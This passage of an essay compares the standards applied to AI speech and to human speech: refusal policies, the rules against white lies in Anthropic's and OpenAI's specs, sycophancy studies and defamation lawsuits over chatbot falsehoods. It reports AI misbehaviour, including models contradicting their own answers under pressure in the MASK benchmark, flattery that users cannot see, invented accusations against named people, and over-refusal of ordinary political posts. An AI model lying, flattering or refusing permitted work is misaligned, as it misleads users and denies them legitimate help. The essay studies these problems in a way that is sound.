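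The Supreme Court's ruling in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* bars any American government from demanding neutrality from a newspaper. The order, however, only sets a condition for government purchases, so a company that doesn't sell to the government can ignore it. The order also can't have started the decline in refusals, which was visible months earlier, though companies may have anticipated what the new administration wanted.

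A year later the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy that would apply beyond government contracts. It asked for public comment on its concern that companies secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions" in answer to factual questions. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, calls that premise speculative and contrasts it with the problem the Oversight Board had measured. No such regulator polices columnists who slant the facts for ideological reasons.

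### Private chats and public posts

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt argue that chatbots should have looser rules than social networks. A chatbot answers one person who asked, whereas a network can show a post to people who never wanted to see it. They would therefore apply most limits when someone publishes the text. A chatbot could add context or opposing facts instead of refusing, and they fear that refusals will drive some users to chatbots that specialise in hateful material. In Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI generated content and who or what is responsible* (2025), Calvet-Bademunt also argues that heavy restrictions on the answers to his own questions narrow the range of views he can find.

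One objection to limiting speech only at publication is that people often ask chatbots for text they intend to publish, such as a Facebook post. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama concede that a company might refuse such requests to make divisive posts a little harder to produce. Platforms also miss a lot, as X's handling of antisemitic posts showed, so limits at publication may not be very effective.

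This reply best justifies refusing requests for bulk production. Few people could write a thousand versions of a post unaided, each in a different voice, and a platform may not recognise the result as one person's work. The reply doesn't justify most of the refusals in the 2024 test, which concerned single posts that Facebook would probably have accepted from anyone. A user who wanted to argue against allowing transgender women in women's tournaments could have written the post in five minutes, and Facebook's rules would have applied whether the user or a chatbot wrote it.

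## Honesty rules that forbid chatbots white lies

Anthropic openly holds its chatbot Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than people and gives its reasons. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values that the company trains Claude to have. It says Claude should not tell even white lies that spare someone's feelings, such as claiming to love an unwanted gift, though it notes that many people see nothing wrong with them.

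### What Anthropic and OpenAI forbid

Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat honesty almost as an absolute rule, though it is not on Anthropic's short list of absolute prohibitions. The rule applies to sincere assertions, which are statements Claude puts forward as true in its own voice. Claude may therefore write a one-sided essay or play a liar in a story. It may also keep an opinion to itself and choose which truths to emphasise, though it should avoid being deliberately vague. If a user shares a dull wedding speech, Claude can praise the one good joke and suggest cutting the rest, but it can't call the speech wonderful.

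Claude's rule against white lies stems mainly from its position. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people will need to trust what these systems say about the world and about themselves. Claude also talks to so many people that it is in what Askell and colleagues call an unusually repeated game, where a lie that seems kind in one conversation can damage trust in later ones.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, follows a similar honesty code, with exceptions for games of bluff, some paperwork and harmless jokes that he corrects within minutes. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, he accepts that many good people tell white lies more freely than he does.

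OpenAI also banned white lies in its 2025 rulebook. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The model should explain that it can't predict her reaction and offer to talk about rebuilding trust. It should not say that she surely will if the user is truly sorry, though a friend might well say so. In another, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating a McRib in a hotel room, and the model breaks the rules if it praises the poem without mentioning that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. The model may still give a natural answer to "how are you?", since that is unlikely to make anyone think it is human.

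In March 2026, OpenAI explained that its models should be polite but stop short of white lies that amount to sycophancy, meaning flattery or agreement that doesn't serve the user. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list changes made in August to its rulebook, the Model Spec, including guidance on questions that rest on false premises and a new section on being clear about what the model can and can't do. The current edition dates from 29 October, when OpenAI reorganised the rules around five values, as *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new edition similar to the old one in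 philosophy and practice.

The two companies differ more over who can lift the rule. OpenAI treats truthfulness as a default that only an explicit instruction can override. In an example from the 2025 edition, a business has built a bot called Fred and doesn't want customers to know it runs on GPT-4. If a customer asks, the model should answer that it isn't sure and is just a bot named Fred. Anthropic also lets businesses rename Claude and keep the underlying model secret, but Claude may not deny being Claude.

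Under the 2025 rules, OpenAI's model could mislead a customer to protect a business's secret, but could not tell a white lie to comfort someone who was upset unless asked to. OpenAI compared the model's handling of secrets to that of a "high-integrity employee", and warned businesses that using the model to mislead people may break the usage policies. By that comparison, the rules hold the model to much the same standard as people on trade secrets, because plenty of employees have similar instructions, but to a stricter standard on lies meant to spare someone's feelings.

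### How often people lie

The best-known figures on everyday lying come from two diary studies in *Lying in Everyday Life* (DePaulo et al., 1996). For a week, 77 college students and 70 other adults wrote down their social interactions and every lie they told. The students reported about two lies a day and the others about one. Most participants didn't consider their lies serious, plan them much or worry about getting caught.

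Not all of these were white lies. Participants told more lies for their own benefit than for someone else's, except in conversations between women, where the two kinds were about equally common. Conversations that contained lies were also somewhat less pleasant and less intimate than the others, though the lies may not have been the cause.

An average of one or two lies a day hides large differences between people. In *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, Serota, Levine and Boster (2010) asked 1,000 American adults about the previous 24 hours. About 60% reported no lies, while roughly 5% of respondents had told nearly half of the lies. Both methods rely on people to report their own lies honestly, so the true numbers may be higher. A chatbot that never told a white lie would still behave like many people on an ordinary day, but the company forbids it from ever telling one, even on occasions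 when many people would.

The baseline also depends on the speaker's role. People expect tactful falsehoods from a friend shown holiday photos, but an editor paid to assess a novel should not call it brilliant just to be nice, and a doctor should not invent a good test result. Users ask chatbots for both friendly reactions and professional judgments, sometimes in the same conversation. A chatbot forbidden to tell white lies is held to a fairly ordinary standard compared with the editor or the doctor.

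### Judging the falsehood instead of the lie

In *Truthful AI*, published a year before ChatGPT, Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the fullest argument for a higher standard. They start from the problem that a lie normally requires a speaker who says something they don't believe in order to deceive, and nobody can easily establish what a machine believes or intends. A company might train a sales bot by rewarding the replies that sell the most mattresses. If false claims about back pain sell mattresses, training will produce more of them, even if nobody at the company decided to deceive anyone. A rule that forbade only intentional lies could miss all of these false claims.

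Evans and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on intent. AI systems should avoid negligent falsehoods, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. The wrong refund rule that Air Canada's chatbot gave would count, because the system could have checked the airline's policy. A chatbot that repeated a medical finding the day before the researchers withdrew it would not have violated the standard.

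The 2025 edition of OpenAI's rulebook came close to this standard in places. It ranked responses from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. When a user asks for the population of Paraguay, a model that gives the 2022 census figure without looking for a newer one breaks the rules. Nobody would call a person dishonest for giving the same slightly outdated figure.

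*Truthful AI* also argues that a rule against every careless falsehood would be unreasonable for people, who misremember things, exaggerate and repeat gossip. Enforcing it would require listening in on private life, and people afraid of penalties would say less. A company, however, can ask a model millions of test questions before releasing it and retrain it if the answers are bad, without the model losing privacy or a right to speak.

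If AI systems write more of what people read and rely on, more people benefit from each improvement in accuracy. Standards set early may also become precedents for later systems. Evans and colleagues want the standards to rise as the technology improves, and other writers have proposed making truthfulness a legal duty.

Researchers now have a rough way to separate a machine's lies from its mistakes. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked models a factual question neutrally, then pressured them to say something else, for instance by assigning them the role of a company's publicist. For practical purposes, a model that contradicts its neutral answer is lying, whatever is going on inside it. Larger models were more accurate in these tests but no more honest. The difficulty of establishing intent is therefore a weaker reason to ignore it than it was in 2021, though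 the method works only where researchers can ask the same question twice.

Evans and colleagues' argument that strict standards burden AI less than humans also applies better to mistakes than to white lies, because the burdens they find smaller for AI fall mainly on speakers. When a chatbot withholds a comforting falsehood, the listener loses that comfort, and it isn't obvious that a grieving person loses less because the speaker is a machine. Someone with many friends can get comfort elsewhere, but someone who talks mostly to a chatbot may not be able to.

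### One error in 10,000

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and makes a harmful error in one of every 10,000, a rate that would be excellent for a person. It would make 10,000 harmful errors a day, or 3.65 million a year.

But two million pharmacists who each spoke to 50 customers a day would also have 100 million conversations a day, and at the same error rate they would also make 10,000 errors. Each pharmacist would err about once every 200 working days, and no newspaper would add the errors up. If what matters is the total number of errors, society should worry equally about the chatbot and the pharmacists.

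The stronger form of the argument is that the chatbot's errors are not independent. All copies of a model share the same faults, so an error in one conversation makes the same error likelier in others. The average number of errors stays the same, but the variation around it changes. For n conversations with error probability p, and a correlation of ρ between the errors in any two of them, the variance of the daily total is

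np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If the pharmacists' errors are independent, ρ is zero and the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is about 100, so nearly every day has between 9,700 and 10,300 errors. If ρ is only 0.01 for the chatbot, the standard deviation is about 100,000. Since the average is still 10,000, most days must have far fewer errors, and a few must have hundreds of thousands. Assuming that all pairs of errors are equally correlated is a simplification, but the effect is real. A fault that affects questions about one election might cause no errors for months and then give everyone in a county the wrong voting date on the same morning.

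Shared faults also make second opinions less useful. A customer whose pharmacist makes an independent mistake can ask another, who has only a one in 10,000 chance of getting it wrong too. If the mistake comes from a fault in a chatbot, a friend who asks the same chatbot will probably get the same wrong answer. Switching to another company's chatbot helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one widely used set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

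People's errors are partly correlated too, since pharmacists learn from the same textbooks and hundreds of newspapers may print one agency's mistake. Shared faults are also easier to repair in a model, because one update can correct every copy, whereas someone would have to find and retrain careless pharmacists one at a time. Correlated errors are therefore a clearer reason to test models carefully and correct them quickly than to demand a lower error rate.

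White lies need a different calculation from accidental errors because they are a policy. Suppose that 30% of the novels people show a chatbot are good. If it praises only the good ones, its praise is completely reliable. If it also praises half of the bad ones out of kindness, it praises 65 novels in every 100, of which 30 are good, so a writer who receives praise has only a 46% chance of deserving it. This illustrates Anthropic's point about repeated games. One kind lie does little harm, but a known habit of telling them makes honest praise less reliable too.

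Scale does not fully explain why Claude faces a stricter rule against white lies than people do. The philosopher Sissela Bok argued in *Lying* (1978) that people who tell white lies overlook how the harm adds up. If everyone told even one a day, that would be more than eight billion lies a day, yet few people want to ban them. Audiences also seem content when a television host with millions of viewers tells every guest that the new film is wonderful. If scale were the only reason for the rule, that host would face nearly the same one as Claude.

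Perceived authority may explain some of the difference. Viewers know that a host's praise is part of the show, while a user who uploads a novel may think the chatbot's assessment is impartial. The user also can't see an awkward smile, which is often how people learn what their friends really thought.

### Who decides what is true

A standard of truthfulness needs someone to judge which statements are false. Evans and colleagues propose institutions that would test AI systems before release and investigate complaints afterwards, but they warn that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. A government that controlled the tests could have every chatbot repeat its account of a war and describe this as a campaign for accuracy.

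The danger of abuse is much smaller for a question like the population of Paraguay than for one like the causes of inflation. A cautious standard could cover only questions with broadly accepted answers and let chatbots report the disagreement on the rest. It would leave out many of the falsehoods people argue about most, but a narrow standard that nobody can easily abuse seems better than a broad one that depends on honest officials.

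A ban on white lies largely avoids the problem, because it requires Claude to say what its own best assessment supports, and nobody has to certify that the wedding speech really is dull. An honest chatbot in this sense can still be confidently wrong about vaccines, while one that passes every official test of truthfulness may be repeating an official falsehood. Judging honesty requires some access to what the model "thinks", whereas judging truthfulness requires an authority on the facts. Anthropic asks for both, since Claude should also be well calibrated, or as confident as the evidence warrants, even where that conflicts with an official body's position.

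### Flattery and what users like

Nearly half of the international sample analysed by Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale asked for truthfulness from AI, though they may have been thinking of facts rather than compliments. In practice, chatbots flatter people a lot. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. Although the written rule is stricter than the human norm, the chatbots' behaviour was looser than people's on this measure.

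*SpecEval* (2025) reports significant gaps between companies' published rules and their models' behaviour, and gives an April 2025 update to GPT-4o as an example. OpenAI withdrew that update within days because the model had become too flattering. Part of the cause is that companies train chatbots on people's ratings of answers. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) summarises research showing that raters can favour answers that agree with them even when those answers are no more truthful. Friends also have some incentive to flatter, but it doesn't come from training on millions of ratings.

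Naveed and Fain tested whether people like the honest version. They created four personas by giving GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. The "objective" persona put accuracy above agreement, the mildly sycophantic one was supportive and criticised gently, the strongly sycophantic one agreed even at the expense of the facts, and the baseline had no special instructions. They measured how often each persona agreed with users' stated views, and how accurate it remained when a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer.

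| Persona | Agreed with the user's stated view | Accurate under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| Baseline | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 89.5% | 8.7% |

In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with a randomly chosen persona. In another, 198 people drafted two emails, including a complaint about receiving the wrong headphones, and revised them with a persona's feedback. Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the baseline. Those who discussed policy with it were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than those who talked to the baseline, but they didn't change them significantly more often. The quality of the finished emails didn't differ significantly either.

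These results are not enough to conclude that people want white lies. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the baseline, though groups of about 50 people could miss a small effect. The policy questions also had no correct answers for a persona to lie about. The objective persona had instructions to point out flaws in people's reasoning, and participants may have disliked the criticism more than the accuracy. A direct test would show people two equally gentle replies to a bad poem they had written, one honest and one dishonest, and tell them afterwards which was honest.

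Naveed and Fain cite other experiments that suggest flattery harms people in ways they don't notice. Cheng and colleagues found that people who talked to a sycophantic AI after a quarrel became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Rathje and colleagues found that flattering political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. In a technical task studied by Bo and colleagues, participants had more trouble correcting their misconceptions when the assistant was sycophantic. These results are stronger evidence for the ban than the ratings are against it, but they concern habitual agreement, and an occasional kind word about a haiku may be harmless.

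The rules also allow exceptions for users who want comfort. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a user could lift the ban on white lies with an explicit instruction, and Claude can play an adoring fan in a role-play the user has set up. Users who have told a chatbot to compliment them aren't deceived when it does.

### Whether a double standard needs a defence

Philosophers have debated double standards for people and machines mostly in relation to how decisions are explained. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics often demand more of algorithms than anyone demands of people. A judge who refuses bail gives reasons, such as the risk that the defendant will flee. Nobody expects the judge to describe the brain activity behind the decision, and the stated reasons may leave out biases the judge is unaware of. Zerilli and colleagues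 think that algorithms should generally have to explain decisions in the same everyday way, and that the demand for more rests on an overly flattering view of human decision-making.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) reply in *Algorithmic and human decision making* that some situations do call for more transparency from algorithms. Everyday reasons work between people partly because people have similar minds and can guess how others will behave, but such reasons are a poor guide to how a machine will behave. If a driverless car ignores a stop sign, an explanation that it "thought the road was clear" doesn't help anyone predict which sign it will ignore next, so engineers need to know how the system works.

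Both sides would accept that a double standard needs a relevant difference between the person and the machine, and this applies to speech too. Zerilli and colleagues' advice to check how people behave before complaining about the machine also applies. A critic who says that chatbots mislead people should compare them with actual salespeople and friends, some of whom mislead people daily.

Their main objection applies less well to white lies. It is strong because people can't explain their own brains, so the critics demand something of machines that no human could supply. People can stop telling white lies, and some do, but they mostly choose not to because the lies are useful to them or kind to others. The case for a double standard on white lies therefore has to show that the lies do more harm or less good when a chatbot tells them. The best argument is that one company's decision determines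 how a chatbot treats everybody, while each person who lies about a jumper decides only for themselves.

The two debates overlap when a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer. The reply explains a decision, but it is also an assertion, so the honesty rules apply to it. People often give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own motives, and listeners seldom hold it against them. Under the standard in *Truthful AI*, a chatbot that confidently explained itself without a reliable way of knowing its own workings would be committing a negligent falsehood, and it would do better to say that it doesn't know.

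## Chatbots sued over false statements

Courts usually become involved when a chatbot's false statement harms an identifiable person or business, and the usual claim is defamation. Nobody can sue over an outdated population figure for Paraguay, even though a chatbot that gives one breaks OpenAI's rules. American courts had seen nine defamation claims over AI output by June 2026, according to *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy.

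### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement of fact about someone, communicated to at least one other person, that harms their reputation. Libel is the written form. The speaker must also be at fault, and in the United States the degree of fault required depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person usually has to show negligence, meaning the speaker didn't take reasonable care to get the facts right. A public figure has to show, by clear and convincing evidence, "actual malice", a legal term for knowing the statement was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The Supreme Court adopted the actual malice rule in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) to protect criticism of public officials.

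A test of what the speaker knew works reasonably well for a columnist. Lawyers can read the columnist's notes and emails, and if two sources had denied the story before it appeared, a jury may conclude that the columnist had serious doubts. There is no such record for a chatbot's answer, because no employee sees it before the user does. OpenAI (2023) argued in an early court filing that it had known nothing about the plaintiff or the answer he was suing over. The company knows that its chatbot makes mistakes, but newspaper editors also know that some of their stories will contain errors.

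Courts therefore look for knowledge among the company's staff. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains that the test is whether Google the company knew of the falsehood, not whether its AI did. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge Adams (2026) also required that the guilty state of mind belong to the people responsible for the publication. At a newspaper, those people are the reporter and the editor. For a chatbot's sentence, they might be the engineers who trained the model, the staff who handle complaints, or nobody. Actual malice is therefore almost impossible to prove for a chatbot's first false answer about someone, and becomes plausible only after somebody has told the company about the falsehood.

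### A false accusation that its reader didn't believe

In 2023 a journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights group. ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT falsely accused the radio host Mark Walters of "defrauding and embezzling funds" from the foundation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false and didn't publish it, but Walters still sued OpenAI.

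Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out her reasons. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because he had seen ChatGPT invent things before, had read OpenAI's warnings, and was using a version whose information predated the lawsuit he asked about. She also found neither negligence nor actual malice. Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert witness, who called its efforts to avoid errors "industry-leading". Walters also admitted that the answer had done him no harm.

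Mark Walters had argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, since it knew the model would produce false statements. Judge Tracie Cason replied that this would make the company liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. The law imposes that kind of liability on some dangerous activities, but not on publishers.

The closest human comparison is a gossip who repeats a rumour to one acquaintance. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) quotes the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that rumour and gossip can be damaging enough to sue over, even though people know they are unreliable. But a gossip would probably have won this case too, if the only listener had disbelieved the story and its subject had admitted that he lost nothing. The result therefore does not show that AI speech is held to a different standard from human speech.

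The reasoning about warnings is more lenient towards OpenAI than the law usually is towards people. A gossip can't normally escape liability by adding "but I'm often wrong", and a newspaper would gain little legal protection by printing a notice that its stories may contain errors. Goldman's blog notes that if OpenAI's warnings are enough to defeat a defamation claim, such lawsuits are pointless. An article from AEI, an American think tank, says the ruling has the benefit of encouraging companies to be open about their products' faults.

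Goldman's blog also points out that OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the industry's standard of care, so it will probably always meet that standard. A court can compare a newspaper's conduct with older journalistic practices, such as calling the accused person before printing an accusation.

People who repeat a chatbot's claims may face more legal risk than the company that runs it. If Riehl had published the accusation as true, he would have done so knowing it was false, which is actual malice. In *Defamation by AI*, Fuller (2026) warns lawyers that claims against people who republish invented material could increase sharply, even if courts keep rejecting claims against AI companies.

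### Lost contracts and unanswered complaints

Wolf River Electric, a solar-panel installer in Minnesota, has a stronger case than Walters. In late 2024, its sales staff noticed that customers were cancelling contracts. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read in Google search results that the state's attorney general had sued the company over deceptive sales practices. There had been no such lawsuit. The company sued Google over its AI Overviews in March 2025, and says none of the pages the Overviews cited contained the claim.

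*Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains why Wolf River's libel suit against Google is stronger. Wolf River doesn't appear to be a public figure, so it probably needs to prove only negligence, and it can point to specific losses, including one contract worth $150,000. It put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110–210 million. Google tried to move the case to federal court, which large companies usually prefer, but asked about two months too late. In January 2026, a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's courts.

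A newspaper that had made up the attorney general's lawsuit would face much the same claim. The January ruling decided only which court would hear the case, so it doesn't show whether Google will be judged more strictly or more leniently than a newspaper. If customers confirm that they cancelled because of the statement, Google can hardly argue, as OpenAI did, that nobody believed it.

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, has sued Google for $15 million over 22 statements that its AI tools generated about him between August and October 2025. They included allegations that he had committed rape, had a criminal record and had stalked a former wife who never existed. Google doesn't claim that any of the statements were true. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case.

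Part of Starbuck's evidence is what the chatbot wrote about itself. He says it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and to having given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe what the chatbot wrote about itself but nothing it wrote about him, and suggested that he had manipulated it into the admission. Adams answered that at this stage a claim needs only to be possible, and that the chatbot might be able to examine its own design and might have accurately reported that Google built it to defame Starbuck.

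This seems to be very weak evidence. A human liar's confession can be valuable because liars usually know why they lied. A language model can write a confession the same way it wrote about the imaginary wife, by producing a plausible continuation of the conversation, which doesn't require access to Google's intentions or its user records. The user count is exact, but a model can invent a precise number as easily as a round one. Adams left the question open for discovery, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its witnesses. The Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?*, a summary of a discussion between Volokh and the law professor Jane Bambauer, calls Delaware's rules for this early stage unusually permissive.

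Starbuck's complaints to Google are better evidence. In December 2023, he posted on X about false statements by an earlier Google chatbot, and a Google employee contacted him the same day. Google's legal department received letters from him on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before any of the 22 statements. If the letters identified the same falsehoods, and the people who could correct them did nothing, a court could find actual malice without considering the chatbot's state of mind.

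The comparison here is with a newspaper or broadcaster that refuses to correct a story. Adams relied on earlier rulings against Fox News, in which a refusal to retract could help to prove malice. So far, the court has treated Google about as strictly as a news organisation, apart from its willingness to consider the chatbot's confession. But a newspaper that receives a complaint can find the article and remove it, whereas Google can't delete a sentence its model hasn't written yet, or predict the next false accusation from a warning about an earlier one. Courts will have to decide whether a company that knows its chatbot falsely accuses a particular person of crimes is responsible for all the later false accusations, or only for the ones he has reported.

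The two newest claims in Volokh's count look even more like ordinary libel suits. Sergii Grybniak sued Google and X over AI-generated statements that federal courts had held him responsible for fraud. American regulators had accused him of fraud, but a court had found only that he sold crypto tokens without registering them, and he settled without admitting the rest. Newspapers are often sued for overstating the contents of court documents, and courts judge them on the same difference between an accusation and a finding.

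### Munich and Air Canada

The Munich injunction against Google arose from a search on 20 January 2026 for the name of one of the two publishers and the German word for "scam". The AI Overview described the company as known for disreputable practices, such as luring customers into subscriptions and billing them for services after telephone calls that never took place. According to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*, some of the overview's claims, including alleged ties to other named companies, did not appear on any of the pages it cited.

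The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied by email that it couldn't process the complaint and directed them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February a search still produced much the same text. In its judgment of 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) treated the overview as Google's own content and forbade the company to repeat the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

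Google wanted the court to treat it as a search engine, which in Germany normally has to act only after being notified of an obvious violation. The judges refused, partly because people need search engines to navigate the internet but can manage without AI Overviews. They also reasoned that the publishers would otherwise have nobody to hold responsible, since the false claims weren't on the websites the summary drew on. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual.

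The court therefore treated Google more strictly than a search engine, and about as strictly as a newspaper. It borrowed a rule from press law that makes a publisher responsible for a false headline even if readers could learn the truth from the article. For the same reason, an "AI-generated" label and a row of links didn't excuse Google. Cason had given OpenAI's warnings much more weight, but she was considering one experienced journalist who had checked the answer, while the Munich judges were considering people who glance at a search page.

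The publishers also didn't need to prove what anyone at Google knew, because German law doesn't require proof of fault for an order against repeating a false claim. An American public figure would have had to prove actual malice to win damages for the same words. This legal difference may explain the different results in Munich and Georgia better than any disagreement about AI does.

Google plans to appeal the ruling, Connor reports for the German broadcaster DW. The company still maintains that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). In September 2025 another German court, in Frankfurt, accepted that Google could be liable for a false overview, but rejected a claim by plastic surgeons because it found the text accurate in context. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*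 (2026) mentions a Berlin decision only days after the one in Munich, and the law firm SKW Schwarz finds that these two courts took different approaches.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the dispute over a bereavement fare, the false statement harmed the person who read it rather than someone it described. The airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". It also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't.

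Air Canada would probably also have lost if a call-centre employee had given Moffatt the same advice, so it was treated no differently for using a chatbot. The outcome differed from *Walters* partly because OpenAI brought an expert to describe its precautions, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. As a small-claims decision, *Moffatt* doesn't bind other courts.

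### Why Section 230 may not help

Section 230, an American law from 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user of X falsely calls a neighbour a thief, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not X. Platforms may lack this defence for text that their own AI generates, because the law counts anyone who helped to create or develop information, even in part, as a provider of it.

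When Grok writes an accusation, the wording comes from the company's own system. The Hoover Institution's summary states that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. John Goldberg of Harvard, in a review of Eugene Volokh's work that Volokh quotes in a post, agrees that companies offering language models are much more exposed to defamation claims than traditional internet platforms, but he thinks Volokh's view of the companies' prospects is in some ways too grim.

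Google could reply, as it did to Wolf River's lawsuit, that an AI Overview merely summarises other people's websites. This argument is strongest when the overview copies a false sentence word for word, because then the website provided the information. It is weak against Wolf River's claim if no website had mentioned a lawsuit by the attorney general. Grybniak's case falls in between, because the AI allegedly exaggerated what real documents said. Similarly, a user who types a false accusation and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar has provided the accusation, even if the chatbot chose some of the words.

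Google didn't rely on Section 230 when it asked Adams to dismiss Starbuck's case. Its three arguments concerned damages, publication to other people and actual malice. It accepted, for the purposes of that request, that an AI output could be defamatory. A company confident of immunity would have had good reason to mention Section 230, though leaving it out doesn't settle whether the immunity applies.

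If Section 230 doesn't cover Grok's output, the law is stricter with X over Grok's words than over the same words posted by a user, because X only hosts the user's post but may count as the writer of Grok's. The law still isn't stricter with the machine than with a human writer, since users have no immunity for their own posts.

### A duty against careless speech

Defamation law doesn't cover most of a chatbot's mistakes. If a chatbot tells a million students that a single treaty caused the Second World War, it damages nobody's reputation, and each student loses very little. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) call this "careless speech": confident, plausible answers that contain small inaccuracies, misleading references, oversimplifications or bias. They think such answers are more dangerous than obvious inventions,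 because even experts may not notice the errors and the damage to shared knowledge builds up slowly.

The idea draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. Frankfurt distinguished liars, who care what the truth is and try to hide it, from bullshitters, who care only whether their words have the desired effect. Calling a chatbot's output bullshit therefore doesn't require showing that the machine lied. Companies train chatbots to give answers that people find helpful and convincing, and Wachter and colleagues argue that the answers are true only incidentally.

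They propose a legal duty for the companies to reduce careless speech by using open and democratic processes to align their models more closely with the truth, and by drawing on a wider and more representative range of sources. They find that European law contains few duties to tell the truth, and that these mostly bind particular professions, sectors or state institutions, and rarely private companies. Their most promising precedent is a German case in which Google was liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions, the phrases that appear as someone types a search. The Munich judges have since gone further, treating AI Overviews as different from both autocomplete and search results.

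The obvious objection to giving AI a duty to avoid careless speech is that people have no general duty to tell the truth. A man in a pub or a newspaper columnist is free to explain a war badly. In 2012 the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to lie about having received military medals, so even a lie about oneself can be protected speech. The duty would therefore create a new difference between the standards for AI and for people.

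Wachter and colleagues instead base the duty on the responsibilities of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and point out that companies advertise chatbots in similar terms. Microsoft compared its Bing chatbot to a research assistant while warning users that it would sometimes misrepresent what it found. A company that sells a chatbot as a research assistant has little reason to object if people hold the chatbot to a higher standard than someone making casual conversation.

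This answers part of the objection. A duty to design a product carefully is also less intrusive than a duty on individuals to be right whenever they speak. But teachers often oversimplify, and nobody sues them for it. Their duties are mainly professional or ethical, and a school deals with a bad history lesson by retraining the teacher or changing the textbook. A similar legal standard for chatbots would still be stricter than what the law demands of most teachers, and courts would need a way to measure a harm that Wachter and colleagues say is hard to quantify.

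### How much the lawsuits explain

Companies have lost few of these cases. In October 2025, PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* cited a Wall Street Journal report that no American court had awarded damages for defamation by a chatbot. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that a court sent a claim against Microsoft to private arbitration and that Meta settled an earlier lawsuit by Starbuck.

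A company that wins a lawsuit may still want to avoid another. Fuller notes that disputes over negligence and actual malice often require expensive discovery, so even a successful defence can be a burden. OpenAI used at least six lawyers from three firms to defeat Walters, who wasn't seeking compensation for any actual loss. That is a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size, but a claim like Wolf River's is not, and a smaller company might struggle to afford either.

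Yet the timing doesn't suggest that defamation claims made chatbots more cautious overall. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of American claims rose to nine, while chatbots became less likely to refuse controversial requests. Most of what they refused had little to do with defamation. A crude poem about a religion, an erotic story or a Facebook post about transgender athletes usually makes no false factual claim about an identifiable person. Other legal risks may matter more for some subjects, including the wrongful-death suits over chatbots' conversations with suicidal users.

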